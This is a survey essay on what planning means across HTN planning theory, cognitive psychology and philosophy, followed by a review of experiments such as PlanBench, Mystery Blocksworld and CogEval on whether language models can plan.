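Planning researchers have long built systems that split tasks into subtasks. Erol, Hendler and Nau wrote in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (1994) that most practical work on AI planning in the previous fifteen years had relied on *hierarchical task networks*, or HTNs. An HTN planner starts from tasks to carry out, whereas a classical planner starts from a goal to reach.

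A *primitive task* is an ordinary action with preconditions and effects. A *compound task*, such as travelling to another city, is one that the planner has to break down further. A *method* is a recipe for doing so, and one task can have several. In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), for instance, an agent can either climb the stairs or take the lift. A *task network* is a collection of tasks with constraints, which can fix the order of the tasks or require a fact to hold before, after or between them.

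Erol and colleagues illustrate this with a trip from Washington to Las Vegas. The traveller wants to go there, get rich, see a show and come home, and the network doesn't specify whether getting rich comes before the show. One method breaks "go from X to Y" into renting a car and then driving. The planner replaces each compound task with the subtasks from one of its methods, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. It then looks for an order in which every task is possible and all the constraints hold. If renting the first car takes all the traveller's money and the show costs $100, the planner has to put getting rich before the show, because otherwise the traveller wouldn't meet the precondition of having $100.

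If $d$ is a task network, the set of plans that solve it is

$$\mathrm{sol}(d) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{comp}(d) & \text{if } d \text{ contains only primitive tasks,} \\[4pt] \displaystyle\bigcup_{d' \in \mathrm{red}(d)} \mathrm{sol}(d') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{red}(d)$ contains every network that can be made by using a method to replace one task in $d$. If $d$ is fully broken down, $\mathrm{comp}(d)$ contains the orderings of its tasks that can be executed from the initial state and satisfy the network's constraints. A plan must result from a finite number of replacements. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), a companion report by the same three researchers, gives an algorithm for finding such plans and proves it sound and complete.

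An HTN plan must follow the recipes to be correct. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it doesn't carry out the task of building one. A round trip is hard to state as a goal because the traveller ends where she started. Erol and colleagues also mention someone who wants to be in New York and has no driving licence. A classical planner might produce a plan in which she learns to drive, but an HTN method can rule that out by allowing driving only for people who already have a licence.

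Erol and colleagues proved that HTNs can express sets of plans that no STRIPS problem can, which contradicted some researchers' view that HTNs were just a trick for making planners faster. They also worked out how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists, and their results for problems without variables show what makes this hard.

| What the task networks may contain | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
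|---|---|
| Any tasks, in any order | undecidable (no program can answer correctly in every case) |
| Any tasks, but always in a fixed sequence | at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and solvable in exponential time |
| At most one compound task, after all the primitive ones | PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning |
| Only primitive tasks, in any order | NP-complete |
| Only primitive tasks, in a fixed sequence | solvable in polynomial time |

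*Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) gives a sharper result for fixed sequences, namely that the problem is EXPTIME-complete (another name for EXP-complete).

The general problem is undecidable even with finitely many states. In STRIPS planning, a plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so a planner can in principle try every plan that doesn't repeat a state, but a compound task may require returning to the same state any number of times. The proof uses the similarity between methods and the rules of a grammar, which replace one symbol with a sequence of others. Erol and colleagues turned two grammars into two compound tasks and chose the preconditions so that the tasks had to take turns and match each other symbol for symbol. A plan then exists exactly when some string can be generated by both grammars, and no program can decide that for every pair of grammars.

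Fixing the order of the tasks makes the problem decidable because the planner then finishes one task before it starts the next. Erol and colleagues conclude that handling interactions among compound tasks is the hardest part of HTN planning. The "decompose" and "sub-plan" steps in the agent surveys leave this part out. HuggingGPT's list of subtasks and dependencies looks much like a task network, but it only shows which subtasks must wait for which. It doesn't include the preconditions and effects that a program would need to find conflicts between subtasks.

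### Knowing the steps and fitting them together

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish planning knowledge from the work of assembling it into a working plan. They include recipes in the style of hierarchical task networks (HTNs) and plans that worked in the past as knowledge. Assembly includes keeping steps from competing for the same resource, such as a couple's money when the task is to plan their wedding.

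A language model trained on thousands of articles about weddings can list the subtasks, such as booking a venue, a caterer and a band and sending invitations, along with the usual steps for each. Such a list is one of the abstract "wedding plans" that Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind. To assemble a plan for one couple, the model would also have to detect conflicts between subtasks, such as two deposits that clash, and change the plan to resolve them.

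Kambhampati and colleagues think that many reports of planning in language models come from settings where the model had to do little assembly. Some tests involve only one subgoal. In others, an agent can recover from almost any mistake and try again. Sometimes a person does the assembly by pointing out errors and prompting the model until the plan works. The training data may also have included nearly the same problem with its solution. In their own experiments, models produced executable plans more often when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another. This fits their explanation, but a problem without interference is easier for any planner, and the models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier.

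The division between knowing the subtasks and assembling them into a plan is useful even to someone who rejects their verdict on language models. The 2025 and 2026 models that solved more than half of Corrêa and colleagues' problems must have assembled correct plans for the problems they solved, because a validator checked every plan. A good list of subtasks from the same models would still be evidence only of knowledge.

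But people often want only an outline that is good enough to start from and that they can change as they learn more. A couple ten months from their wedding cannot know which florists will be free or whether an uncle will come, so they cannot write a sequence of actions that is certain to work, and a detailed attempt would soon be out of date. Wei and colleagues allow for such outlines by separating correctness from executability. On their account, a plan made of high-level steps can be correct even if nobody could execute it as written. A person can work out what a step like "book a caterer" involves, but Wei and colleagues say that most real applications need both properties, particularly when a robot or a computer will carry out the plan.

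Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) makes an older version of this argument about human action in general. It objects to theories that explain people's activity as building and running plans that resemble computer programs, because such theories treat contingency and improvisation as marginal. On a view like Agre's, adjusting to circumstances is a large part of acting sensibly, so interleaving small plans with observations isn't an inferior substitute for planning everything in advance. Huang and colleagues add a practical objection to formal methods, that somebody has to translate the request into a formal notation and a few errors in the translation can make the whole attempt fail.

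This is a good reply, but repair depends on someone noticing the mistake while it is still easy to fix. Kambhampati and colleagues cite news reports about travel guides written mostly by language models. The guides disappointed buyers, who had taken them for usable plans and presumably found the problems only once they were travelling.

Whether a chatbot has planned also depends on who notices that its subtasks conflict. If a chatbot arranging a wedding checks the venue's January deposit before paying the band, and asks the band to wait, it has fitted the subtasks together itself, only later than a classical planner would have. If the couple spot the conflict and tell the chatbot to fix it, they have done that part of the planning, even though the wedding may go just as well.

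## What do psychologists and philosophers mean by planning?

People plan errands and weddings without a validator to check their plans, and usually without knowing everything that will matter. Psychologists have studied how people plan since the mid-twentieth century, and philosophers have asked what having a plan commits a person to.

Until about 1960, many American psychologists explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response and saw no need for anything in between. Their opponents held that even a rat in a maze has some kind of map in its head. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram side with the opponents in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). But they accept the critic Guthrie's objection that this theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", because a map explains what the rat knows but not why it walks to the food.

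Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed that plans fill this gap. They defined a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order in which an organism carries out a series of operations, much as a program does for a computer. The basic unit of a plan is a loop. For example, someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if not, and checks again.

These plans can be vague. In one of their examples, you decide while brushing your teeth to answer a pile of letters after lunch. You don't list the letters or think about stamps, because you can work out those details when the time comes. In hierarchical task networks, "answer the letters" would be a compound task for which you have not yet chosen a method.

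Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs to solve problems as people do, and compared the programs' steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud. In their best-known method, *means-ends analysis*, a program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looks for an action that would reduce it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. Suppose a couple's wedding guests are staying thirty miles from the venue. The couple could hire a coach, but the coach company needs a headcount, so their next goal is to get replies to the invitations. STRIPS, the robot program that gave classical planning its way of describing actions, also used means-ends analysis. The method has trouble with the three-block problem because it deals with one difference at a time.

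### A day of errands

In both of these accounts, planning works downwards from a goal. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) found that people plan in a less orderly way. Their report, *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, which led to their better-known 1979 article, defines planning as deciding in advance what to do to reach a goal. They collected thirty transcripts from five people who thought aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town.

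In the transcript, the participant's day starts at a health club at 11:00. They must collect a car by 5:30, would like to see a film, and have ten other errands, including lunch with a friend and a trip to the vet. They first sort the errands into those that have to be done and those that can wait. While looking for the nearest one, they notice several in the southeast of town and decide to head that way. When the experimenter points out some closer shops, they switch to a plan with two clusters of errands, one in the northwest and one in the southeast. Going through the new plan in their head, they realise that they would reach the grocer's before noon and the vegetables would rot, so they go back to the original plan. Later they add a stop at the newsstand, which they had classed as optional, because the route goes past it.

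So a detail about vegetables changed the overall plan, and a convenient street changed the goal. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this *opportunistic* planning, because people work on whichever part of the plan looks most promising at the moment. In their model, many independent "specialists" propose decisions and record them on a shared "blackboard", where other specialists can build on them. *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, 1979) describes a computer simulation of the model.

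The finished plan includes every errand and leaves 25 minutes to spare before the film, but the participant mistakenly schedules a ten-minute stop at the florist from 11:05 to 11:10. A validator that tracked time would reject the schedule, though in practice the spare time would cover the missing five minutes.

The sample was only five people, and Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth chose this transcript because it illustrated their points well. People may also plan differently when the task is clearer. Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, argues that people can picture the goal accurately at the outset only when the task is well defined, and that more often they start with a general sketch and refine it as they act. In experiments where participants had to find a short route through a set of points (the travelling salesman problem), they changed their strategy along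 the way.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman focused on what a plan does once someone has it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that because people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their future selves, it helps to settle some questions early and leave the rest open.

Once the couple have decided on a June wedding, they don't reconsider the month every time they look at a venue. They next have to decide where to hold it, and they can rule out venues that are full in June. They can still change their minds about the month, but they need a reason to reconsider it. Bratman also thinks people's plans should be consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and that people should settle on the necessary means in time. If the couple still intend to marry in June but have done nothing about a venue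 by May, their planning has gone wrong, even if each of their decisions so far was sensible.

Bratman distinguishes having a plan from knowing a procedure. Someone who reads a wedding checklist in a magazine knows how to organise a wedding but may not intend to get married. Like the checklist, a sequence of actions in PDDL is a plan only in the sense of a procedure.

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, cite both Bratman and the 1960 book for the view that planning is reasoning about what to do. Most recent work in psychology and neuroscience defines planning more narrowly, with more detail about how the reasoning works.

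### Simulation and habit

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the field by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the best expected result. Researchers usually contrast planning with habit, which means repeating actions that have worked well before. They call planning *model-based* choice and habit *model-free* choice, where the "model" is a person's or animal's knowledge of what leads to what.

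Say a woman goes out for lunch every day. Turning left takes her to a bakery, which she rates 8 out of 10, and turning right takes her to a noodle bar, which she rates 5. If she chooses by habit, she needs to store only one number for each turn, $Q(\text{left})$ and $Q(\text{right})$. After each lunch, she moves the number for that turn a fifth of the way towards her rating $r$ of the meal:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + 0.2\,\big(r - Q(a)\big).$$

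After many lunches, her stored numbers are 8 for left and 5 for right, so she turns left. One morning a colleague mentions that the bakery has closed. The number for left stays at 8, because it changes only when she goes to lunch. She turns left and gets nothing, and the number falls to 6.4. It falls to 5.12 the next day and 4.10 the day after. That is below 5, so she turns right on the fourth day. If she chose by simulation, she would work out that left leads to the bakery and that the bakery is now worth nothing, and she would turn right on the first day.

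Before the bakery closed, nobody could have told from her behaviour which method she was using. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (2025) describes how stored values save the work of simulating but mislead when goals or distant consequences change.

Even after the reward changes, she could turn right immediately without simulating the walk step by step. She could have stored where each turn leads, but not how good it is, and combined this with her current ratings of those places. Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss this method, the *successor representation*, and place it at one end of a continuum with step-by-step simulation at the other. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing the streets instead of the food, because her stored record of where each turn leads would then be out of date.

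A standard laboratory test of planning is the two-step task. Participants choose between two pictures, each of which usually leads to its own second pair but occasionally to the other picture's pair. They then choose from the second pair and may win money. After a win that follows one of these rare switches, a participant acting from habit would tend to repeat the first choice, while one who plans using a correct understanding of the task should choose the other picture, because it leads to the winning pair more often. The original study found a mixture of habit and planning. Since then, some researchers have argued that more sophisticated habit learning could look like planning in this task, and others that planning based on a misunderstanding of the task could look like habit.

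Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells that normally fire in particular places fire in sequence along the paths ahead, and these sweeps closely match where the rat then goes. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, compared findings from several species with the kinds of planning algorithm used in AI. They concluded that the way brains represent future states is "focused, depth-limited, and serial", meaning that the search covers only some of the options, stops after a certain number of steps, and follows one possibility at a time. They thought the data were not yet sufficient to determine the details of the algorithm.

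A single decision can also combine planning and habit. Someone can look a few steps ahead and then rely on a stored sense of how good the resulting situation is. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* reports that people combine the two, and that they look fewer steps ahead under time pressure.

### How far ahead people look

The Tower of London is a traditional test of planning. The participant has three coloured balls on three pegs, which can hold one, two and three balls respectively, and must reach a target arrangement by moving one ball at a time, in as few moves as possible. Researchers typically count the extra moves and measure the pause before the first move. The puzzle has only 36 arrangements, and a poor score doesn't show what went wrong. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling the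 Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* that simple tasks like this weren't designed to separate the abilities that planning requires.

Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used four-in-a-row for this purpose. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and there are about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, far too many to search completely. The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves in a human-like way and adjusted its settings until it predicted each person's moves as well as possible. It scores a position $s$ by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row:

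$$V(s) = w_c V_c(s) + c_b \sum_i w_i f_i(s, \text{black}) - c_w \sum_i w_i f_i(s, \text{white}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_i$ counts patterns of type $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives them. $V_c$ rewards pieces near the centre, with weight $w_c$. The factors $c_b$ and $c_w$ weight the patterns of the player about to move differently from the opponent's, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The program then looks ahead from the most promising position it has found so far, assumes that each side will choose its best reply, and drops moves that look much worse than the best one. After each round of search, it stops with some probability. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do.

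To measure a person's planning depth, the researchers run the program with that person's settings on thousands of positions and average the length of the line of play it rates best. Chen and colleagues give the range as four to six moves, counting both players' moves, with more expert players planning deeper. The full search also predicted people's moves better than a version that considered only the immediate result of each move. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for language models. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) suggests that complete beginners plan much less.

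Researchers infer these depths from people's moves, and the inferences depend on the program describing human thought well. Estimates for chess come from various methods and differ widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies that found top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another that put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

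Whether someone appears to have trouble planning can also depend on the test. Holton and colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. In four-in-a-row, ten patients looked less far ahead than people without the damage and overlooked more patterns. In the two-step task, thirty patients did no worse than the comparison groups, but none of the groups showed much sign of planning.

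People search to different depths in different problems. Eluchans and colleagues gave participants 90 puzzles in which they had 60 seconds to collect every "gem" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time worked in some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, which people could avoid only by thinking up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared people's paths before their first reversal with those of eight simple programs, which looked between one and eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, the program that was most often the best match for people looked just far enough ahead to solve those puzzles.

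The study doesn't show how people knew how much planning a puzzle needed. They may have judged it at a glance, or started with a shallow search and gone deeper when it failed. Their choices became more erratic as the puzzles required more depth. When the researchers added random moves to the programs to allow for this, a program that adapted its depth explained behaviour no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead, though it still did better than programs with any other fixed depth. The results cover only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually persistent. Participants also favoured points with well-connected neighbours over points on the shortest route. This would have kept more options open if their first idea failed.

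### Choosing subgoals to save thinking

The number of possible routes grows quickly as you plan further ahead. With three possible turns at each of six corners, there are $3^6 = 729$ routes. If you know a good halfway point, you can plan each half separately and consider only $27 + 27 = 54$ shorter routes.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) based a theory of how people break tasks into smaller ones on this saving, in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. (Carlos Correa, a psychologist, is not the Corrêa whose group compared language models with planners.) In their example, someone leaving work has to post a letter but rarely walks from work to the post office. She knows the way to a café roughly on the route, and the post office is easy to find from there. Going by the café may make the walk slightly longer but requires less thought.

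In the theory, the value of heading from place $s$ to subgoal $z$ is

$$R(s,z) = \sum_{\pi,\,t} P(\pi, t \mid s, z)\,\big(-|\pi| - t\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the route that the person's search method finds, $|\pi|$ is its length, and $t$ is the time spent searching. A long walk and a long think both count against a subgoal. The person chooses the series of subgoals with the highest total value on the way to the destination. The best set of subgoals for a neighbourhood is the one that gives the highest value averaged over all the journeys she might make there, so a café that helps with many journeys is a better choice than one that helps with a single trip. Whether a subgoal helps at all depends on the search method. For someone who wanders at random until she arrives, having to pass the café first only makes the search longer.

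To test the theory, the researchers had people learn their way around networks of eight places. They used thirty networks and arranged the places randomly in a circle, so that distance on the screen gave no clue to the route. After 30 practice journeys, the participants said which places they would use as subgoals. The theory fitted the answers of the 806 people in the analysis better than two rival theories of what decomposition is for. A simple rule, choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes, fitted even better. The theory helps explain why that rule is useful, because the two usually give the same subgoals when the person searches in one particular way.

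The subgoals people named were also somewhat related to the routes they took. When a journey had several equally short routes, participants' choice of route agreed with their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The difference is small, but it suggests that participants weren't naming subgoals only because the experimenter asked.

On this account, choosing subgoals is part of planning, because people choose them according to how much easier they make the rest of the search. Someone who copies a wedding checklist from a magazine makes no such choice. The experiment left out the hardest part of decomposition, which is handling subgoals that interfere with each other. Passing through the café never makes the post office harder to reach, whereas stacking A on B makes it harder to put B on C.

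### How this compares with classical planning

The errand-planner's day fits the classical definition poorly. The participant didn't know how long the queues would be and guessed how long each errand would take. The goal also changed during planning, as the participant added optional errands because they were on the way. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth write that people may have to plan when the goal, the possible actions or their effects are unknown or likely to change, and that a plan may offer only a good chance of success. In one of their examples, a parent goes out to do errands and leaves an adolescent to make dinner, so the plan depends on whether dinner gets made.

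Human search isn't guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, either. Someone who looks five moves ahead and ignores unpromising options will miss some solutions. People can produce valid plans, as they do when they solve the Tower of London. But if planning required a guarantee of finding a plan, or a guarantee that every plan will work, very little of what people do would qualify. Occasional failure is therefore weak evidence that a person, or anything else, isn't planning.

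The cognitive accounts are stricter than classical planning in other ways. Suppose someone has walked the same route to work every day for ten years and no longer thinks about it. A validator would accept the route, but on the simulation account that person isn't planning. Planning requires some knowledge of what each action leads to, and a choice that depends on the predicted results. The choice should therefore change when the person learns that a street has closed. The earlier psychological accounts add that the plan must guide the person's later actions, and Bratman requires a commitment that lasts long enough to shape later decisions.

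A person can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. If the woman going to lunch hears about the bakery as she reaches the corner, imagines both options and turns right, she has planned by simulation, though she has committed herself to little beyond the next few minutes. A couple who choose June by tossing a coin haven't simulated anything, but they have a plan in Bratman's sense if they then turn down venues that are full in June and book their holiday for July.

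## Why did many researchers conclude that language models cannot plan?

The conclusion that language models cannot plan comes mostly from experiments done between 2022 and 2024. Newer models have since overtaken all the ones tested, so the results don't describe today's models. But some of the arguments for the conclusion are about how any language model works, and if they were right, they would apply to today's models too.

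Before these experiments, the evidence that models could plan was largely anecdotal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) says that a model whose user keeps correcting its plan is like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues.

### PlanBench

In June 2022, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues introduced a test that removed human judgement from the scoring, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The first version used only Blocksworld, and the paper reported results for GPT-3. Their expanded version, *PlanBench* (2022), has about 26,250 prompts and adds Logistics, another planning-competition domain, in which trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities.

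A program generates a random problem in PDDL and uses fixed templates to turn it into English. The prompt gives the rules ("I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time"), usually one solved problem, and then a new problem to solve. Another program turns the model's answer back into formal actions, and a validator checks them.

In one example, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then the red block, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. The plan is valid, but moving the red block was unnecessary, so GPT-4 used six actions when four were enough.

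Two of PlanBench's eight kinds of test require a model to write a plan, and the other six cover related skills such as checking a plan or revising one after an unexpected change. GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems. It did slightly worse, at 31.8%, when it only had to predict how the blocks would be arranged after a given list of actions. Its best score was 87%, on a test where the prompt showed a solved problem and then repeated it with part of the goal removed. It could have passed every problem in that test by copying the plan from the prompt.

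To find out how hard the problems are for people, the researchers gave 50 participants one Blocksworld problem each, drawn at random from the same 600. The participants read the same rules as the models and saw one worked example. Thirty-nine of them (78%) came up with a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although the instructions didn't ask for optimal plans. With only 50 participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, but it was clearly far above GPT-4's.

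The figure of about 12% that Kambhampati and colleagues cited for GPT-4 is an average across all the domains in the 2023 study. GPT-4 solved around a third of the Blocksworld problems, and 14% of the Logistics problems when the prompt included an example. Older models did much worse, with GPT-3 solving 6 of the 600 Blocksworld problems.

### Mystery Blocksworld

The researchers also changed the names in the problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block on the table has the property "planet". The prompt still states every rule, and the structure of each problem stays the same. Another version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners didn't depend on knowing a particular domain.

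Conventional planners treat names as arbitrary labels, so changing the names doesn't affect them. But when the prompt contained no example, the change cut GPT-4's correct plans from 210 to one.

Newer models did better on Blocksworld but hardly improved on Mystery Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues tested ten ordinary language models for their 2024 study of o1. The best result on Blocksworld was 62.6%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. None of the ten reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, although GPT-4 had scored 9% in the 2023 study when given an example that tracked the state after every action.

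| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (with one example) | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (a conventional planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### From low scores to "approximate retrieval"

The group argued that the models weren't planning at all, not just planning badly, and that the plans they got right came from something like memory. Kambhampati calls this "universal approximate retrieval" in his column for Communications of the ACM. He compares it to answering the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to think, but a candidate today has probably read the answer, so a good reply is weak evidence that they can reason.

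Obfuscation was meant to distinguish between the two possibilities. A system that works from the stated rules should do equally well whatever the names are, while one that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should fail without the familiar words. Two smaller results in the 2023 study also suggested that the models were not working from the rules. Instruct-GPT3, an early version of GPT-3.5's predecessor, often failed on a problem it had already solved when the prompt contained a different example. And GPT-3 solved only about 20% of the test problems after further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems.

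These results show that the models depended heavily on familiar names, but it is less clear that the models were retrieving plans. A model might construct a new plan but rely on what it knows about blocks and hands to keep track of the rules. Such a model would also fail on Mystery Blocksworld. The group had no human results for the disguised version, so nobody knew how much the names helped people.

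The retrieval claim was also hard to refute with better scores. Kambhampati accepted that more training on planning problems might raise a model's accuracy, but said this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. On that view, evidence against the claim would have to come from success on problems whose wording the model could not have seen.

In experiments on graph colouring by Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 was also no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one. Many researchers had hoped that a model could improve its plans by criticising them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this difference is irrelevant if the model is only retrieving text, because retrieving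 a correct criticism needn't be any easier than retrieving a correct plan.

GPT-4 looked slightly better at checking plans in PlanBench, where it judged 58.6% of them correctly. For a faulty plan, it also had to identify what was wrong. It scored 34.3% at writing plans, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, since the single word "valid" is enough when checking a valid plan. Still, a checker that is wrong about two times in five is a poor guide to fixing a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

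### CogEval

A separate negative result came from cognitive science. In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's first Claude, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. They adapted experiments on how people learn and use cognitive maps, which are internal representations of how places or things connect. The original experiments used pictures and videos, so the models were unlikely to have seen the questions in training.

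In one task, a lobby has two doors. Behind one, a chain of rooms leads to a chest with $10, and behind the other, a similar chain leads to $50. The model is then told that the first chest now holds $100, or that two of the doors further along have swapped destinations, and must choose a door in the lobby. As with the bakery that closed, choosing from habit would now be wrong. Other tasks asked for the shortest route, a shortcut or a detour. The tasks used six different maps, described as rooms, as people who know each other, or as related objects.

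GPT-4 scored 0.99 out of 1 on average when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. After a change in the rewards, it averaged 0.67. It had most trouble with maps made of tightly connected clusters. In one task, finding the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at the setting that makes its answers least random. The models invented connections, went in loops or took needlessly long routes. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans used a connection that didn't exist.

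The models did worse on a branching map of seven places than on one with twelve places in parallel lines, so the size of the map didn't explain their failures. Momennejad and colleagues noticed that on the simpler maps, the prompt spelled out every route from start to finish. A model could succeed by picking out a route and changing one step. On the clustered maps, the prompt gave only single connections, and the model had to join them up. The models could list those connections correctly when asked but still failed to make a route out of them.

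Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models lacked cognitive maps. They had no results from people on the same text prompts, so it is hard to say how bad the models' scores were. Later evidence complicates their explanation. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave eleven newer open models two facts, such as "Alice has a daughter Beth" and "Beth has a daughter Carol", and asked about a third. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, and could do the same with made-up names.

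Qin and colleagues then combined pieces of a model's internal activity from different prompts. When they put Eve's activity in Beth's place, the model answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. So the models represented the family's structure separately from the names in it. The models mostly stored single links and joined them when a question required it, rather than working out the whole map in advance. That could be why a model can list every connection and still make mistakes on a long route, but Qin and colleagues didn't test this, because their problems involved only three people and two links.

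### The first reasoning model

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than earlier models. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the same 600 Blocksworld problems, and it solved 97.8% of them, a higher rate than the human participants had achieved. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, while none of the ordinary models in the same study reached 5%.

The Mystery problems were already public, so o1-preview's training data might have included them. The researchers therefore made a new version with random names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems. Recalling plans from its training data is unlikely to explain this result. They also tested it on Logistics problems, where it solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. Ordinary names still helped a great deal, but the model could solve many problems without them.

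The group changed its description accordingly. It still described ordinary language models as doing "approximate retrieval", but called o1 an approximate reasoner, a new kind of system. As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI had trained o1 to produce useful reasoning before its answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If so, the training may have included something like the corrections that Kambhampati and colleagues had named as the exception.

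However, the model was far from reliable. The original problems had three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and optimal plans of 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

It also did badly on problems with no solution, identifying only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld goals as impossible. For 54 it wrote out a full plan, and for the other 19 it gave an empty plan without explanation. With random names it identified 16%, and it wrongly labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. Earlier models almost never labelled a problem impossible, whether it was or not.

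It also took 40 seconds on average for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, while Fast Downward solved them all in about a tenth of a second each.

### Can a fixed amount of computation per token be enough?

Apart from the experiments, some researchers argued that language models could not plan even in principle. One argument starts from the fact that a model does the same amount of computation for every token, whereas a planner may need a moment for one problem and an hour for another. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that no such system can do "principled reasoning on its own". They suggested asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. No method can settle that in every case, yet the model will say yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else.

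This is a good argument about models that answer immediately. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what changes when a model writes intermediate steps first. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. When it writes something down and reads it back, it goes through all the layers again with new information, so the written text can serve as working memory. For an input of length $n$, the problems the model can solve depend on how many steps it may write.

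| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in a small class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| about $\log n$ | at most, problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| about $n$ | among other things, anything a finite-state machine can |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

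A finite-state machine reads a list of symbols and updates its state after each one. Following a plan in a fixed planning task is a problem of this kind, with actions as the symbols and the transition function $\gamma$ as the machine's rule. Under standard conjectures, a transformer cannot simulate every such machine on long inputs without writing intermediate steps, but one step per symbol is enough. Similarly, it cannot always tell whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets without writing steps, but about $n^2$ steps are enough.

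The proof that written steps add power shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each machine step. It relies on some idealised assumptions, such as that the transformer can divide its attention exactly equally among several tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for models that calculate with limited precision.

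Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, saying that prompting a model to reason step by step, or training it on step-by-step data, changes the nature of the original prompt or training. That was reasonable in early 2024, when a person often had to supply the method, but the point is weaker for a reasoning model, which adjusts how much it writes without being told to. On the same 600 problems, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random ones.

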